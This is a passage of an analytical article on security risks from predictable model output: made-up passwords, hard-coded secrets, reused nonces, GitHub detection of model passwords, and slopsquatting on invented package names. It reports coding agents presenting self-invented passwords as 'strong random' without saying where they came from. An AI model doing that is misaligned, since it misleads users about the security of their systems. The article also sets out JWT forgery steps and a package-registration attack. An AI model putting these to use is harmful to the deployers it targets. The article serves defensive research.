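Claude Code with Opus 4.5 usually made up the password, though it sometimes ran `openssl rand`. In one example, it reasoned that the request was too simple to need any tools, and its reply didn't mention where the password came from. With Opus 4.6, Claude Code usually ran a secure command, but when Irregular changed "Please generate a password" to "Please suggest a password", it made one up instead. Gemini-CLI with Gemini 3 Flash reacted to the two wordings in the same way.

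Few people would notice any difference between those requests. "Generate" may sound more like a job for a program and "suggest" more like a request for an idea, but Irregular reports the effect without testing an explanation. Whether a model runs a command depends on the tokens it samples, like the rest of its output, so a small change in wording can change the outcome.

A long chain of reasoning didn't reliably help. At a very high reasoning setting, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes used a secure source, but in several attempts it wrote the password itself and called it a "strong random password". In one run, the reasoning of the older GPT-5.2-Codex included a plan to generate the password "locally, without external tools". But the model runs on OpenAI's servers, and the external tool it avoided would have made the password safe. The plan also included confirming with the user, but the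 model's questions covered only the length and types of character. In another run, the password in the model's reasoning differed from the one in its reply, apparently because it had generated a second one.

A coding agent's reply can look the same whether or not the agent ran a generator to create a password or key. To find out, a user has to check the record of the commands the agent ran.

Irregular also tried ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, whose agent can click links and fill in forms. When the agent registered a new user on the discussion site Hacker News, it chose a password the model had made up. This is a single example, and an attacker would have to guess that Atlas had created the account and then get past any limit on login attempts.

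### Secrets nobody asked for

In ordinary programming work, the request often doesn't mention a password. When Irregular asked some agents to "set up a secure MariaDB server", a kind of database, they often generated the password securely. When it asked for a MariaDB server and then told the agent to "configure a root user on the server", the model might make up the password itself. Both requests need a strong password because the root user has full control of the database.

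Irregular published several pieces of code and configuration that agents had written. One sets the root password of a MariaDB database to `Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB`, which looks random. Another contains a key for a web service, `sk-metrics-4f8a9c2e1b7d3f6a0e5c8b9d`, in which, as Irregular notes, digits and letters alternate. The part after the second hyphen has 24 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. A random string of this kind would alternate throughout, starting with a digit, with probability

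(10/16 × 6/16)^12 ≈ 1 in 36 million

The key has other patterns too. Its first ten digits include each digit from 0 to 9 exactly once, and its letters go through all six from a to f before repeating any, then go through all six again. An attacker who knew these rules would have

10! × 10² × (6!)² ≈ 2^47

keys to try, instead of 2^96. Patterns found by studying one key may not hold for the next, so 47 bits isn't an estimate of the model's entropy. But it is very unlikely that a random generator produced this key.

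A script for setting up a "secure" PostgreSQL database used the password `P0stgr3s!S3cur3#2024`. It combines the product name, the word "secure" and a year, with digits replacing some letters. Cracking programs routinely try such substitutions. A careful reviewer would also notice this password, but would be less likely to notice the MariaDB one.

Larger studies confirm that models often write credentials directly into code, a practice called hard-coding. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports that hard-coded credentials made up 7.2 per cent of the weaknesses found in generated Python, 18.5 per cent in Go and 27.8 per cent in Java. The credentials often appeared in code that connects to a database. These percentages don't show how many programs contained a hard-coded credential.

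Models seem to do much better when they write code to generate random values than when they make up the values themselves. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined 3,032 ChatGPT conversations containing code that generates random numbers and found only 17 cases of a weak generator, 15 of them in Java. It searched for known patterns, so it may have missed some cases. A model that usually picks a suitable generator for a program's users may also still make up the program's own password.

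### The same secrets in thousands of applications

For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), the security company Invicti measured how often secrets recur across 20,656 web applications. Its researcher Bogdan Calin generated the applications from prompts, without editing the code. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-Max, a version of DeepSeek V3 and several smaller ones. Invicti sells a website vulnerability scanner and has since added the recurring secrets to the list that the scanner tries.

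Calin wanted the applications to differ as much as possible. In the podcast episode Invicti's *20,000 Apps Under the Sea*, he explains that he first had several models list popular technologies, requirements and themes, such as managing money. He then combined these at random into prompts for "production-ready" applications and varied the temperature. Generating all the applications took about two days.

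Although the applications were varied, they often contained the same secrets. The string `supersecretkey` appeared in 1,182 applications, or 5.7 per cent, and came from several models. Each model also had its own set of common secrets. GPT-5 used `supersecretjwt` most often, while Claude Sonnet often used `your-secret-key-change-it-in-production`. Many applications also came with ready-made logins, such as admin@example.com with the password "password".

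If all 1,182 applications used `supersecretkey` to sign their login tokens, an attacker's first guess would work against 5.7 per cent of the collection. The real figure must be lower, because Calin counted every application that contained the string, whatever its purpose. These applications also never went live, and people who deploy such code may replace the secrets first. Calin released the whole collection, so other researchers can check how each application uses the string.

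Invicti's experiment also didn't test agents. The models received a prompt and returned the files as text, with no command line to run a generator. That makes the made-up secrets more excusable, but the models could have left each secret blank or written a set-up script to generate it during installation.

### From a known secret to an administrator's account

Many of the recurring secrets sign JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). When a user logs in, the server gives the browser a token, which the browser sends with later requests so that the user doesn't have to keep entering a password. The token has three parts, separated by dots. The header names the signing method, and the payload contains facts about the user, such as an ID number, a role and an expiry time. Both are merely encoded, so anyone who has the token can read them. The third part is a signature, usually

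signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret, header + "." + payload)

The HMAC-SHA256 function combines the secret and the text into a 256-bit value that nobody can feasibly compute without the secret. When the server gets a token back, it repeats the calculation and accepts the payload if the result matches the signature.

Anyone who knows the secret can therefore write a payload that the server will trust. The attack goes as follows:

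1. The attacker registers as an ordinary customer and copies the token from the browser.
2. The attacker computes the signature of the token's header and payload with each secret on a list of common ones, until one result matches the token's real signature.
3. The attacker changes the role in the payload from "customer" to "admin" and signs the new version with the secret.
4. The attacker puts the forged token in the browser and reloads the page.

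Calin forged a token for a restaurant ordering application that GPT-5 wrote with `supersecretjwt` as its signing secret. The token gave him access to the administrator's pages, where he could manage orders and menu items.

The second step is an offline attack that doesn't require a stolen database, because one ordinary account gives the attacker everything needed to check guesses. HMAC-SHA256 is fast, so an ordinary computer can try tens of thousands of common secrets in well under a second. Using a deliberately slow hash for users' passwords wouldn't slow this attack, because the attacker never guesses a password.

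A predictable signing secret is worse than most other credentials that coding agents make up, because an attacker who guesses it can impersonate any user if the server relies on the signed token alone. A guessed website password usually opens just one account, and a database with a weak password is fairly safe if it accepts connections only from the application's own network.

### Placeholders and attempts at randomness

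`supersecretkey` and `Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB` are both bad secrets, but they probably have different causes. The first is a placeholder. People who write tutorials and sample projects use strings like it so that the code will run, and expect readers to replace them. Calin thinks models learned these strings from such examples. Mode collapse isn't needed to explain them, since a base model would often write a placeholder too.

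The MariaDB password looks like an attempt at a random choice. It need not have appeared in anyone's code. The likely cause is the same concentration of probability that makes models repeat passwords in chats.

The two causes can also work together. Programmers have written many different placeholders, so copying explains why a model would use one of them but not why GPT-5 uses one so much more often than the others. Calin suggests that each company trains its models on somewhat different code. Tuning could also have strengthened a preference that GPT-5's base model already had. Comparing how an open model's base and tuned versions complete the same configuration files could distinguish between these explanations.

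Placeholders are easier for defenders to catch than random-looking strings. Anyone who reads `your-secret-key-change-it-in-production` can see that it needs replacing, and a scanner can search for a list of such strings. A reader can't tell from looking at `Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB` that a model made it up.

Calin has noticed that some newer models include the name or type of the application in the placeholder, as in `cooking-site-key-change-in-production`. This makes the secrets more varied but not much harder to guess, since an attacker can see what kind of site it is.

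A placeholder does no harm if somebody replaces it, but programs often run even when nobody does. The usual advice is to keep secrets in environment variables, which the operator sets outside the code. The web service in Irregular's example reads its key from such a variable, but if the variable is empty, it uses the `sk-metrics` key in the code. The PostgreSQL script does the same with its password. An operator who forgets to set the variable gets no error message, and the program starts with a secret that anyone with the code can read.

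DryRun Security, a company that sells automated code review, found this problem in a test of three agents and published the results on 11 March 2026 (Brightmoor, 2026, *The 87 Percent Problem*). It asked Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to build a browser racing game, among other things (Help Net Security, *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*). The specifications were realistic but included no guidance on security. All three versions of the game had a hard-coded fallback for the JWT secret.

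Explicit instructions may prevent coding agents from hard-coding secrets. *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) describes 12 sessions in which either Claude Code with Opus 4.6 or Codex with GPT-5.4 built the same web application. The prompts told the agents to read the JWT secret from an environment variable and to make the program fail immediately if the variable was missing. Automated scanners found no hard-coded secrets in any of the 12 versions.

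The two tests used different models as well as different prompts, so the comparison doesn't prove that the instructions caused the difference in results. Scanners can also miss passwords and keys. Someone still has to choose a value for the variable, and if they ask an agent to suggest one, the program may again end up with a string that the model made up.

### Fixed values in encryption code

Besides a secret key, common encryption methods take a second value, called an initialisation vector (IV) or a nonce, short for "number used once". A nonce isn't secret and is normally sent with the encrypted message. For the widely used method AES-GCM, it only has to be different for every message encrypted with the same key. A simple counter can therefore supply good nonces, even though it would be useless as a source of passwords. A constant written into the program is suitable only if the program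 uses a new key for every message.

AES-GCM uses the key and the nonce to produce a stream of random-looking bits, S, and combines it with the message by the exclusive-or operation (⊕), which outputs 1 wherever two bits differ. If two messages, P1 and P2, have the same key and nonce, they also have the same S, so the encrypted versions are

C1 = P1 ⊕ S and C2 = P2 ⊕ S

Combining any value with itself gives zero, so when an attacker combines the two encrypted messages, S disappears:

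C1 ⊕ C2 = P1 ⊕ P2

The attacker has learned how the two messages differ without knowing the key. If one of them is a standard form or a greeting that the attacker can guess, the attacker can recover the other, up to the length of the shorter message.

Reusing a nonce also lets an attacker forge messages. AES-GCM attaches a tag to each encrypted message so that the recipient can detect changes. The tag is f(C, H) ⊕ M, where f is a known polynomial, H is a secret value that depends only on the key, and M depends on both the key and the nonce. With the same nonce, M is the same in both tags and cancels out:

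tag1 ⊕ tag2 = f(C1, H) ⊕ f(C2, H)

H is now the only unknown. The equation has a limited number of solutions, which the attacker can test. With H, the attacker can easily compute M for any nonce already seen and attach valid tags to altered messages.

A fixed IV does less damage in CBC, an older way of using the same cipher, where it mainly reveals when two messages begin the same way. The damage from a fixed value therefore depends on the code around it.

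In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how often models make such mistakes. They wrote 150 programming tasks involving cryptography, each in three versions. One version encouraged an insecure shortcut, one gave no guidance on security, and one explicitly asked for good practice. Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each of the 450 prompts five times in Python.

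Depending on the model, between 56 and 89 per cent of programs had at least one flaw, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate. Asking for secure code reduced the share of flawed programs only slightly, from 74.2 to 71.7 per cent across all the models. GPT-5.1 Codex did worse with this request than without it.

These rates cover 58 types of flaw, so they aren't the share of programs with fixed IVs or reused nonces, though mistakes with IVs and keys were among the most common. Manolov and colleagues also found that secure prompts often prevented the mistake they warned against but not others. A model might stop using a fixed IV, for example, and still fail to check whether anyone had altered the message. GPT-4o judged all the programs, and its verdicts were about 86 per cent accurate on the 210 that people also checked.

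Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, counted reused nonces and fixed keys. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder for 240 Rust programs that used one of two similar encryption methods, AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. Only 56 of the programs compiled, so the rest could not be run. They report vulnerabilities in 57 per cent of those that compiled, but nearly all the findings concern poor error handling, which could let an attacker crash the program. One program reused a nonce, and one had a fixed key.

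Neither case seems to be an example of mode collapse in a random choice. The first program took its nonce from a secure generator but used it for two encryptions, so the fault was in the program's logic. The fixed key was `an example very very secret key.`, almost certainly a placeholder. The second "very" makes the phrase exactly 32 bytes long, the size the method requires.

Two serious flaws in 56 programs is a low rate, but far fewer than 56 of the programs may have been distinct. Elsayed and colleagues set the temperature to zero and requested ten programs for each combination of model, method and prompt. All 20 of DeepSeek Coder's working programs came from two of these combinations, so many of them may have been nearly identical.

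Elsayed and colleagues also ran CodeQL, a widely used code scanner, on the 56 programs. It missed both the reused nonce and the fixed key, so a clean scan doesn't guarantee that code is free of such flaws. It also raised two false alarms about fixed values in another program, where the code filled the value with secure random bytes before using it.

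## Searching public code for passwords made by models

Coding agents sometimes make up passwords in tests, but the tests don't show how often those passwords end up in real software. One way to find out is to search GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, because programmers often leave passwords in the code they upload.

Irregular tried this on a small scale by searching GitHub for two fragments, `K7#mP9`, common in passwords from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and `k9#vL`, common in those from Gemini 3. The searches found dozens of results, including test code and set-up instructions. These are unlikely to be coincidences, since a random 16-character password from a set of 70 characters has only about a 1 in 11 billion chance of containing a particular six-character fragment. But Irregular calls these examples anecdotal. They don't show how common such passwords are, because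 there is no count of all the passwords searched and the searches miss any password without one of the two fragments.

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked passwords and keys, followed this up in 2026 with a much larger study. It built statistical profiles of the passwords that 40 models generate and compared them with 34 million passwords from GitHub.

### Passwords from forty models

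GitGuardian collected 200 passwords from each model, or 8,000 in all. The models came from 11 providers and included both commercial and open ones.

Only 35 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were distinct, the lowest share of any model. Irregular reported 60 per cent for the same model, but from a sample of 50 passwords, and the share falls as a sample grows. The share was between 50 and 60 per cent for the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The GPT-5 models never repeated a password, though distinct passwords can still be easy to guess.

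Nearly all the models followed some variation of the same pattern, which cycles through a capital letter, a digit, a symbol and a lowercase letter. Many also reused longer fragments. Llama 3.3 70B put `Gx#8dL` in 96 per cent of its passwords, and Mistral Medium 3.1 put `x7#pL9` in 65 per cent. GitGuardian calculates that the Mistral fragment is 448 billion times as common as it would be by chance. That figure seems to assume the fragment can start in only one position, but a 16-character password has 11. Correcting for this reduces the factor to about 40 billion, which doesn't change the conclusion.

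Some fragments appeared in passwords from several companies' models. The pair `L2` occurred with 10 of the 11 providers, in 27 per cent of passwords on average, and `#kL9` with four. GitGuardian doesn't explain the overlap. The models may have learned from some of the same public text, or from one another's outputs.

GitGuardian's results agree only partly with earlier tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always started its passwords with a capital letter, as the reader of Schneier's post had found. But GitGuardian reports that Claude Opus always started with a lowercase letter, whereas 60 per cent of the passwords in Irregular's list from Opus 4.6 start with a capital. The fragment `vQ7!mZ` appeared in 6 per cent of GitGuardian's passwords from GPT-5.2 and in 42 per cent of Irregular's. These differences are much too large to be sampling error. Their cause is unclear because GitGuardian doesn't give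 its prompt or temperature. A profile built from one prompt could easily miss passwords that people get with another.

### How a Markov chain scores a password

GitGuardian's profiles are Markov chains. In the simplest kind, the probability of each character depends only on the character before it.

Training such a chain means counting how often each character follows another. Suppose a sample contains three short passwords, `k7#L`, `k7#m` and `k9#L`. All three start with k, followed by 7 in two of them and 9 in the other, so the chain gives 7 a probability of 2/3 after k and 9 a probability of 1/3. Both digits are always followed by #, and # is followed by L in two passwords and m in one.

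To score a string, the chain multiplies these probabilities:

P(x1 x2 … xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × … × P(xn | xn−1)

For `k7#L`, this gives 1 × 2/3 × 1 × 2/3 = 4/9. The string `k9#m` gets 1/9 even though it isn't in the sample, so the chain can detect new passwords that follow a familiar pattern, which a list of known passwords can't do. A string starting with L gets a probability of zero, but programmers usually give unseen characters and pairs a small probability so that one unusual character doesn't rule out a whole password.

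Longer strings have lower probabilities simply because they involve more multiplications. A common way to put them on the same scale is perplexity:

perplexity = P(x1 x2 … xn)^(−1/n)

A string's perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely characters the chain chooses between at each step. It is about 1.2 for `k7#L` and 1.7 for `k9#m`. If a chain gave the same probability to each of the 94 printable characters on a standard American keyboard, every string would have a perplexity of 94.

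With one chain per model, the same scores can suggest which model wrote a password. If all the models are equally likely beforehand, the probability that model A wrote the string x, assuming that one of them did, is

P_A(x) / ( P_A(x) + P_B(x) + P_C(x) + … )

GitGuardian trained chains for individual models and for model families or providers, and one for all the passwords together. It then tested them on a second set of generated passwords. The chains identified the right model in 55 per cent of cases and the right provider in 65 per cent. A blind guess among 40 models would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. The mistakes tended to be between similar models or providers.

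Irregular had suggested that passwords could reveal which model helped write a file. But about a third of the attributions to providers were wrong, so a single password is only weak evidence of which model was used.

The general chain's average surprisal, which is higher for less probable strings, was half as high for models' passwords as for random strings or ordinary passwords. This difference is useful, but an average doesn't show how many ordinary passwords score as low as models' passwords do. In a search through millions of passwords, even a tiny overlap could produce many false matches.

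### What the search found

The 34 million passwords came from GitGuardian's monitoring of public code on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. GitGuardian counted a password as model-generated if one model's chain and one provider's chain each identified it with more than 75 per cent confidence and its perplexity under the general chain was below 100. It left out xAI's models because they often produce passwords built from ordinary words, such as `SecureKey789!`, so their chain would have also matched weak human passwords.

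About 28,000 passwords met these conditions, or 0.08 per cent of the total.

| Provider | Passwords flagged | Share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7,951 | 28% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6,643 | 24% |
| Google | 3,184 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 2,812 | 10% |
| Amazon | 2,661 | 9% |
| Mistral | 1,710 | 6% |
| Meta | 1,498 | 5% |
| Cohere | 1,405 | 5% |
| DeepSeek | 182 | 0.6% |
| Microsoft | 91 | 0.3% |

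The table is a poor guide to which models people use to make passwords. A model with a rigid pattern is easier to recognise, so it will get more flags than a less repetitive model that people use just as often. The chains also attribute some passwords to the wrong provider.

Most of the flagged passwords were in JSON files, which programs use for both settings and stored data. Some of these may be test data that protects nothing. Some passwords in other file types look more serious. About 1,800 of the files were .env files, which hold a program's environment variables and which programmers are supposed to keep out of public code. The secrets in them included encryption keys and passwords for outside services. GitGuardian also found a flagged password in a Terraform file, which software uses to set up servers automatically, where it was the default password for the new machines.

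GitGuardian found flagged passwords in the settings that connect programs to databases and websites, and infers that some people must be asking chatbots for passwords. That inference would not hold for services that a coding agent had set up itself.

At least one of GitGuardian's examples looks genuine. A database password from a .env file shares the run `9mP2v` with the MariaDB password that an agent wrote in Irregular's tests. Two random 16-character strings of letters and digits share a run of five characters in only about one in six million pairs. But GitGuardian picked this example, so it isn't evidence about the other 28,000.

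### How many of the flags are right?

GitGuardian doesn't report how often its method flags passwords that people chose or that ordinary generators produced. This false-positive rate matters a lot because nearly all of the 34 million passwords presumably came from people or ordinary generators. If the rate were 0.01 per cent, about 3,400 of the flags would be false. At 0.05 per cent, 17,000 would be false, well over half of the total. At 0.08 per cent, false flags would account for the whole total.

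A test with a very low false positive rate could therefore still be wrong about most of the passwords it flags. GitGuardian's false positive rate can't be much above 0.08 per cent, or it would have flagged more passwords, but the study doesn't rule out a rate close to that.

The false-positive rate could be estimated by testing passwords committed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. GitGuardian has tracked secrets on GitHub since 2021. Hardly any of the passwords from before the release can have come from a chatbot, so almost every flag would be false. If 5,000 of 10 million such passwords were flagged, the false-positive rate would be about 0.05 per cent. GitGuardian doesn't report such a test.

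The confidence thresholds may do little to distinguish passwords made by models from those made by people. GitGuardian doesn't explain how it calculates confidence, but if it compares the chains only with one another, as in the formula above, the calculation is valid only if a model wrote the password. Suppose Anthropic's chain gives a person's 16-character password a probability of 10^−40, and the other chains together give it 10^−42. The confidence that an Anthropic model wrote it is then 99 per cent, although a uniform random generator would be hundreds of millions of times more likely than Anthropic's chain to produce that password.

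The perplexity limit would reject that password, but it isn't obviously strict. A limit of 100 admits strings whose characters have an average probability as low as just over 1 in 100, which is slightly less than the 1 in 94 for characters chosen uniformly from the keyboard. A password near the limit could just as well have come from a password manager. Most random strings should score far above 100, because they contain pairs of characters that models rarely use. How many fall below it depends on details of the chain that GitGuardian doesn't give.

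The flagged passwords appeared at a steady average of about 1,500 a week, which doesn't settle whether models made them. False flags would produce a steady rate if people kept committing ordinary passwords at about the same pace. Real cases might have been expected to increase as AI coding spread, but agents could have cancelled out that growth by getting better at running secure generators.

GitGuardian found that 41 of the 8,700 commits (sets of changes to code) containing a password flagged as coming from an Anthropic model had a label naming Claude as co-author. GitGuardian says this confirms that agents generate passwords and write them into code on their own.

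But 41 is about what you would expect if the flags had nothing to do with Claude. According to GitGuardian's annual report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), commits with Claude Code as co-author made up 0.4 per cent of the public commits the company scanned in 2025. At that rate, 8,700 commits chosen at random would include about 35 with the label. Claude Code's share grew quickly, and at December's rate of roughly 1.3 per cent the expected number would be more than 100. The 41 labels therefore add little support for the count. The flags could still be right, because the label is optional and someone who copies a password from a chat into a file leaves no trace of Claude in the commit.

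The same report found that commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2 per cent in 2025, about twice the normal rate of 1.5 per cent, though the gap had nearly closed by December. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* applies this finding to AI assistants in general, but the figure is for Claude Code alone. It also covers secrets of every kind, including keys that a company issued and a programmer pasted into the code, so it doesn't show how often Claude made up a password.

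Passwords are hard to identify reliably in code because they can be almost any string, while keys from large services often have a recognisable format. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Detection of Password Leakage from Public GitHub Repositories*, noted that existing tools concentrated on secrets with distinctive formats. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes the challenge of bringing the precision of its AI-based detection closer to that of its format-based detection. Some of the 34 million strings may therefore not be passwords. Future searches may also be harder to compare with this one, because GitHub has added an AI detector that looks for passwords before code is uploaded (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push*).

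Some counts of leaked secrets are much more reliable. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a search of 224 million public code collections. The company, which works on secret scanning, tried each credential with the service that had issued it and counted only those that still worked. No similar check exists for who made up a password, because a successful login shows that the password is real but not whether a person, a password manager or a chatbot wrote it.

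The count could also be too low. The chains identified the right model in only 55 per cent of cases even before GitGuardian required 75 per cent confidence, so the thresholds probably reject many passwords that models did make. For example, a password from one of two similar versions of Claude may fit both chains about equally well, so that neither match reaches the required confidence. The search also misses passwords from models outside the sample and placeholders such as `supersecretkey`. GitGuardian doesn't say what share of known model passwords would pass all its thresholds, so there is no sound way to correct the total.

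GitGuardian concludes that the problem is "not widespread". This seems right for public code, at least for passwords that look like those in its sample. Even if all 28,000 flags are correct, they represent only about one password in 1,200. The true share could reach 1 per cent only if the thresholds missed more than nine in ten genuine cases. The conclusion is also more credible because a more alarming one would have helped GitGuardian promote its own tool for scanning what coding agents write, which it recommends at the end.

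### From recognising passwords to guessing them

A Markov chain can generate strings as well as score them, so an attacker could use one to decide which passwords to try first. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) lists Markov models among the traditional password-cracking methods that people have refined over decades. The attacker would only need to change the training data, using a language model's passwords instead of people's.

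GitGuardian says this would be much more efficient than trying every combination, but doesn't measure how many guesses a typical password would take. Against Claude Opus 4.6, a chain built from pairs of adjacent characters may do worse than a simple list of repeated passwords, because the chain gives some probability to strings the model never produces. The chain should be more useful against the GPT-5 models, whose passwords share fragments but rarely repeat in full.

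Anyone can read the passwords that GitGuardian found on GitHub, so an attacker doesn't need to guess them. Guessing matters for passwords in private code and on running systems, which the search didn't cover. According to GitGuardian's annual report, companies' internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets written into the code. That comparison covers secrets of all kinds, and GitGuardian doesn't say how many of the secrets in internal repositories came from a model.

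## Invented package names that recur

Predictable output can help an attacker even when nobody has asked the model for something secret or random. Code from a language model usually relies on packages, which are software that other people have published. Python programmers get most of their packages from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. The command `pip install <name>` fetches the package with that name from PyPI, and the package can run its own code during installation.

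Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Normally the install command then fails and does no harm. But anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask a model for a lot of code, collect the invented names, publish malicious packages under them and wait for other people to get the same recommendations. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, from "AI slop" and "typosquatting", the older trick of registering likely misspellings of popular packages.

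The attack works only if the model gives the false package name again after the attacker has registered it. An excellent target is therefore a name that the model gives to everybody with the same common problem, since one that comes up once in a million requests is almost worthless to the attacker.

### Asking the same question again

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025. The models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript. Half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers identified the packages by searching for install commands and by asking the model which packages were required, once for the code it had written and once for the original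 task.

Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7 per cent did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2 per cent for OpenAI's models and 21.7 per cent for the open models.

The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and ran each one ten more times. The model repeated the false name all ten times for 43 per cent of the prompts, at least twice for 58 per cent (including that 43 per cent), and never for 39 per cent. On these figures, a single repeat of a prompt would have produced the false name again about half the time.

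Low temperature may explain some of this. In the main experiment, the open models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but listed packages at 0.01, a setting that almost always selects the most likely token. If the repetition test used the same settings, a false name that came directly from the original task would return nearly every time, while one that depended on newly written code might not return at all. This could explain why so few names returned in only some of the repetitions.

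The test also repeated the exact prompt, whereas real users word their requests differently.

### Current models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The results below come from the paper's November version, for which Churilov rechecked every name against the live registries and corrected the earlier figures.

| Model | Share of package names that were false | Share of responses with a false name |
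|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

These rates are close to those of OpenAI's models in the older study, and DeepSeek's open model is no longer much worse than the commercial ones. The comparison is approximate, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements in the code, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models for lists. The prompts may also have been in the newer models' training data, since they had been public for over a year.

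In the study, false names recurred across prompts and models. The five models had 104 invented names in common (an earlier version of the paper gave 127). These make up less than 5 per cent of the 2,282 different false names, but 42 per cent of the 6,363 times a model gave a false name. On average, each model gave each of the 104 about five times, mostly in answer to different prompts. The study can't show how often a repeated prompt gives the same false name, because each model answered each prompt only once.

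Spracklen and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the different false names each came from only one model. This percentage counts rare and common names equally, but an attacker cares about the common ones. By registering one of the 104 names that all five models produced, an attacker could reach users of every model.

Collecting the names is cheap. Churilov estimates the cost of generating all the code at about $1,160.

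### Is this mode collapse?

A recurring invented package name shows that the model's probability is concentrated, but that isn't enough to call it mode collapse, which requires many equally acceptable answers. Only a few packages are suitable for extracting tables from a PDF file, for example, so a good model should recommend the same ones repeatedly. An invented name is a problem because the model is concentrating probability on a wrong answer.

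Many of the invented names follow recognisable patterns. For example, `react-codeshift` seems to combine two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Churilov suggests that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name or by the name of a module inside it, and that models from several companies then learn the same mistake. Each company tunes its own models, so false names that all the models produce are more likely to come from shared training text than from tuning.

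*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) examines false package names for the programming language Rust. A third of the false names lacked a hyphen that the real name has, such as `httpresponse` for `http-response`. Of the most frequent false names, 39 per cent came from other languages or systems.

The study's overall rate of 22 per cent is probably too high, though. Five of its ten most common "invented" names are `trefcell`, `tu32`, `ttcplistener`, `thashset` and `tpoll`, which are all ordinary Rust terms with a t in front. The program that extracted the names probably treated the code for a tab (`\t`) as a letter t. Other names, such as `thread`, are parts of Rust's standard library, so the program may have counted some correct code as invented packages.

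In their USENIX study, Spracklen and colleagues report that 38 per cent of invented package names differ from the nearest real name by three to five single-character edits. This doesn't show how many are combinations of two real names. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* repeats a misleading claim by the security company Aikido that the study found 38 per cent to be such combinations.

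Tuning could still make a learned mistake more repetitive. Suppose a base model gives a false name 60 per cent of the time and the real one 40 per cent, and raters can't tell which is real. Raising these probabilities to the power of 3, as in the typicality account, would increase the false name's share to 77 per cent. If the real name had been more likely, the same sharpening would have made the false one rarer. No one seems to have tested this by comparing how often false names recur in base and tuned versions of the same model.

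### What temperature changes

Always choosing the most likely token eliminates only a minority of false package names, which suggests that random sampling isn't their main cause. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models gave false Python names 24.7 per cent of the time with ordinary sampling and 19.3 per cent of the time when they always chose the most likely token. But the second setting also gives everyone who sends the same prompt to the same model the same false name, which helps an attacker.

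Spracklen and colleagues found that models invented more package names at high temperatures. GPT-3.5's rate rose to 31.8 per cent at a temperature of 2, and the open models gave more false names than real ones at their highest temperatures. Zheng, Guan and Liu, however, found no significant effect of temperature in Rust.

A higher temperature could spread the errors over more names, making each less useful to an attacker. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found a similar effect with agent skills, which are sets of instructions that users install for their AI agents. For models with web search, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 hardly affected the rate of false names but often changed which false name the model gave. A determined attacker can still register several variants.

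### Researchers' tests and real attacks

The best-known registration was a test by Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security. According to Root.cz, he noticed that models kept recommending `huggingface-cli` instead of the real package, `huggingface_hub`, and published an empty package under the false name. In three months it had more than 30,000 downloads, and Alibaba had copied the install command into the documentation of one of its projects. Download counts can include automated scanners and mirrors, so the number of people who followed a model's advice was probably lower, but Alibaba's documentation shows that at least some did.

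On 14 January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered `react-codeshift` on npm before anyone else could. He reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it, and that his empty package was soon getting downloads. Aikido traced the name to a single upload of 47 skills written by a language model, which people had copied, adapted and translated. A name that a model invents only once may therefore become a target if people copy the output widely enough.

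Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that models also invent the names of code repositories and skills, and that these false names recur across models.

Evidence of real attacks is weaker. Root.cz reports that Koi Security exposed a malware campaign called PhantomRaven in October 2025 and linked the campaign's package names to slopsquatting. A name that looks like a model's invention doesn't prove that the attacker found it by querying a model, or that any victim got the name from one.

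Churilov's study gives a rough idea of how often people register these names. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names had become real packages. One contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the code of the other 22, and some may belong to researchers or to developers who liked the name.

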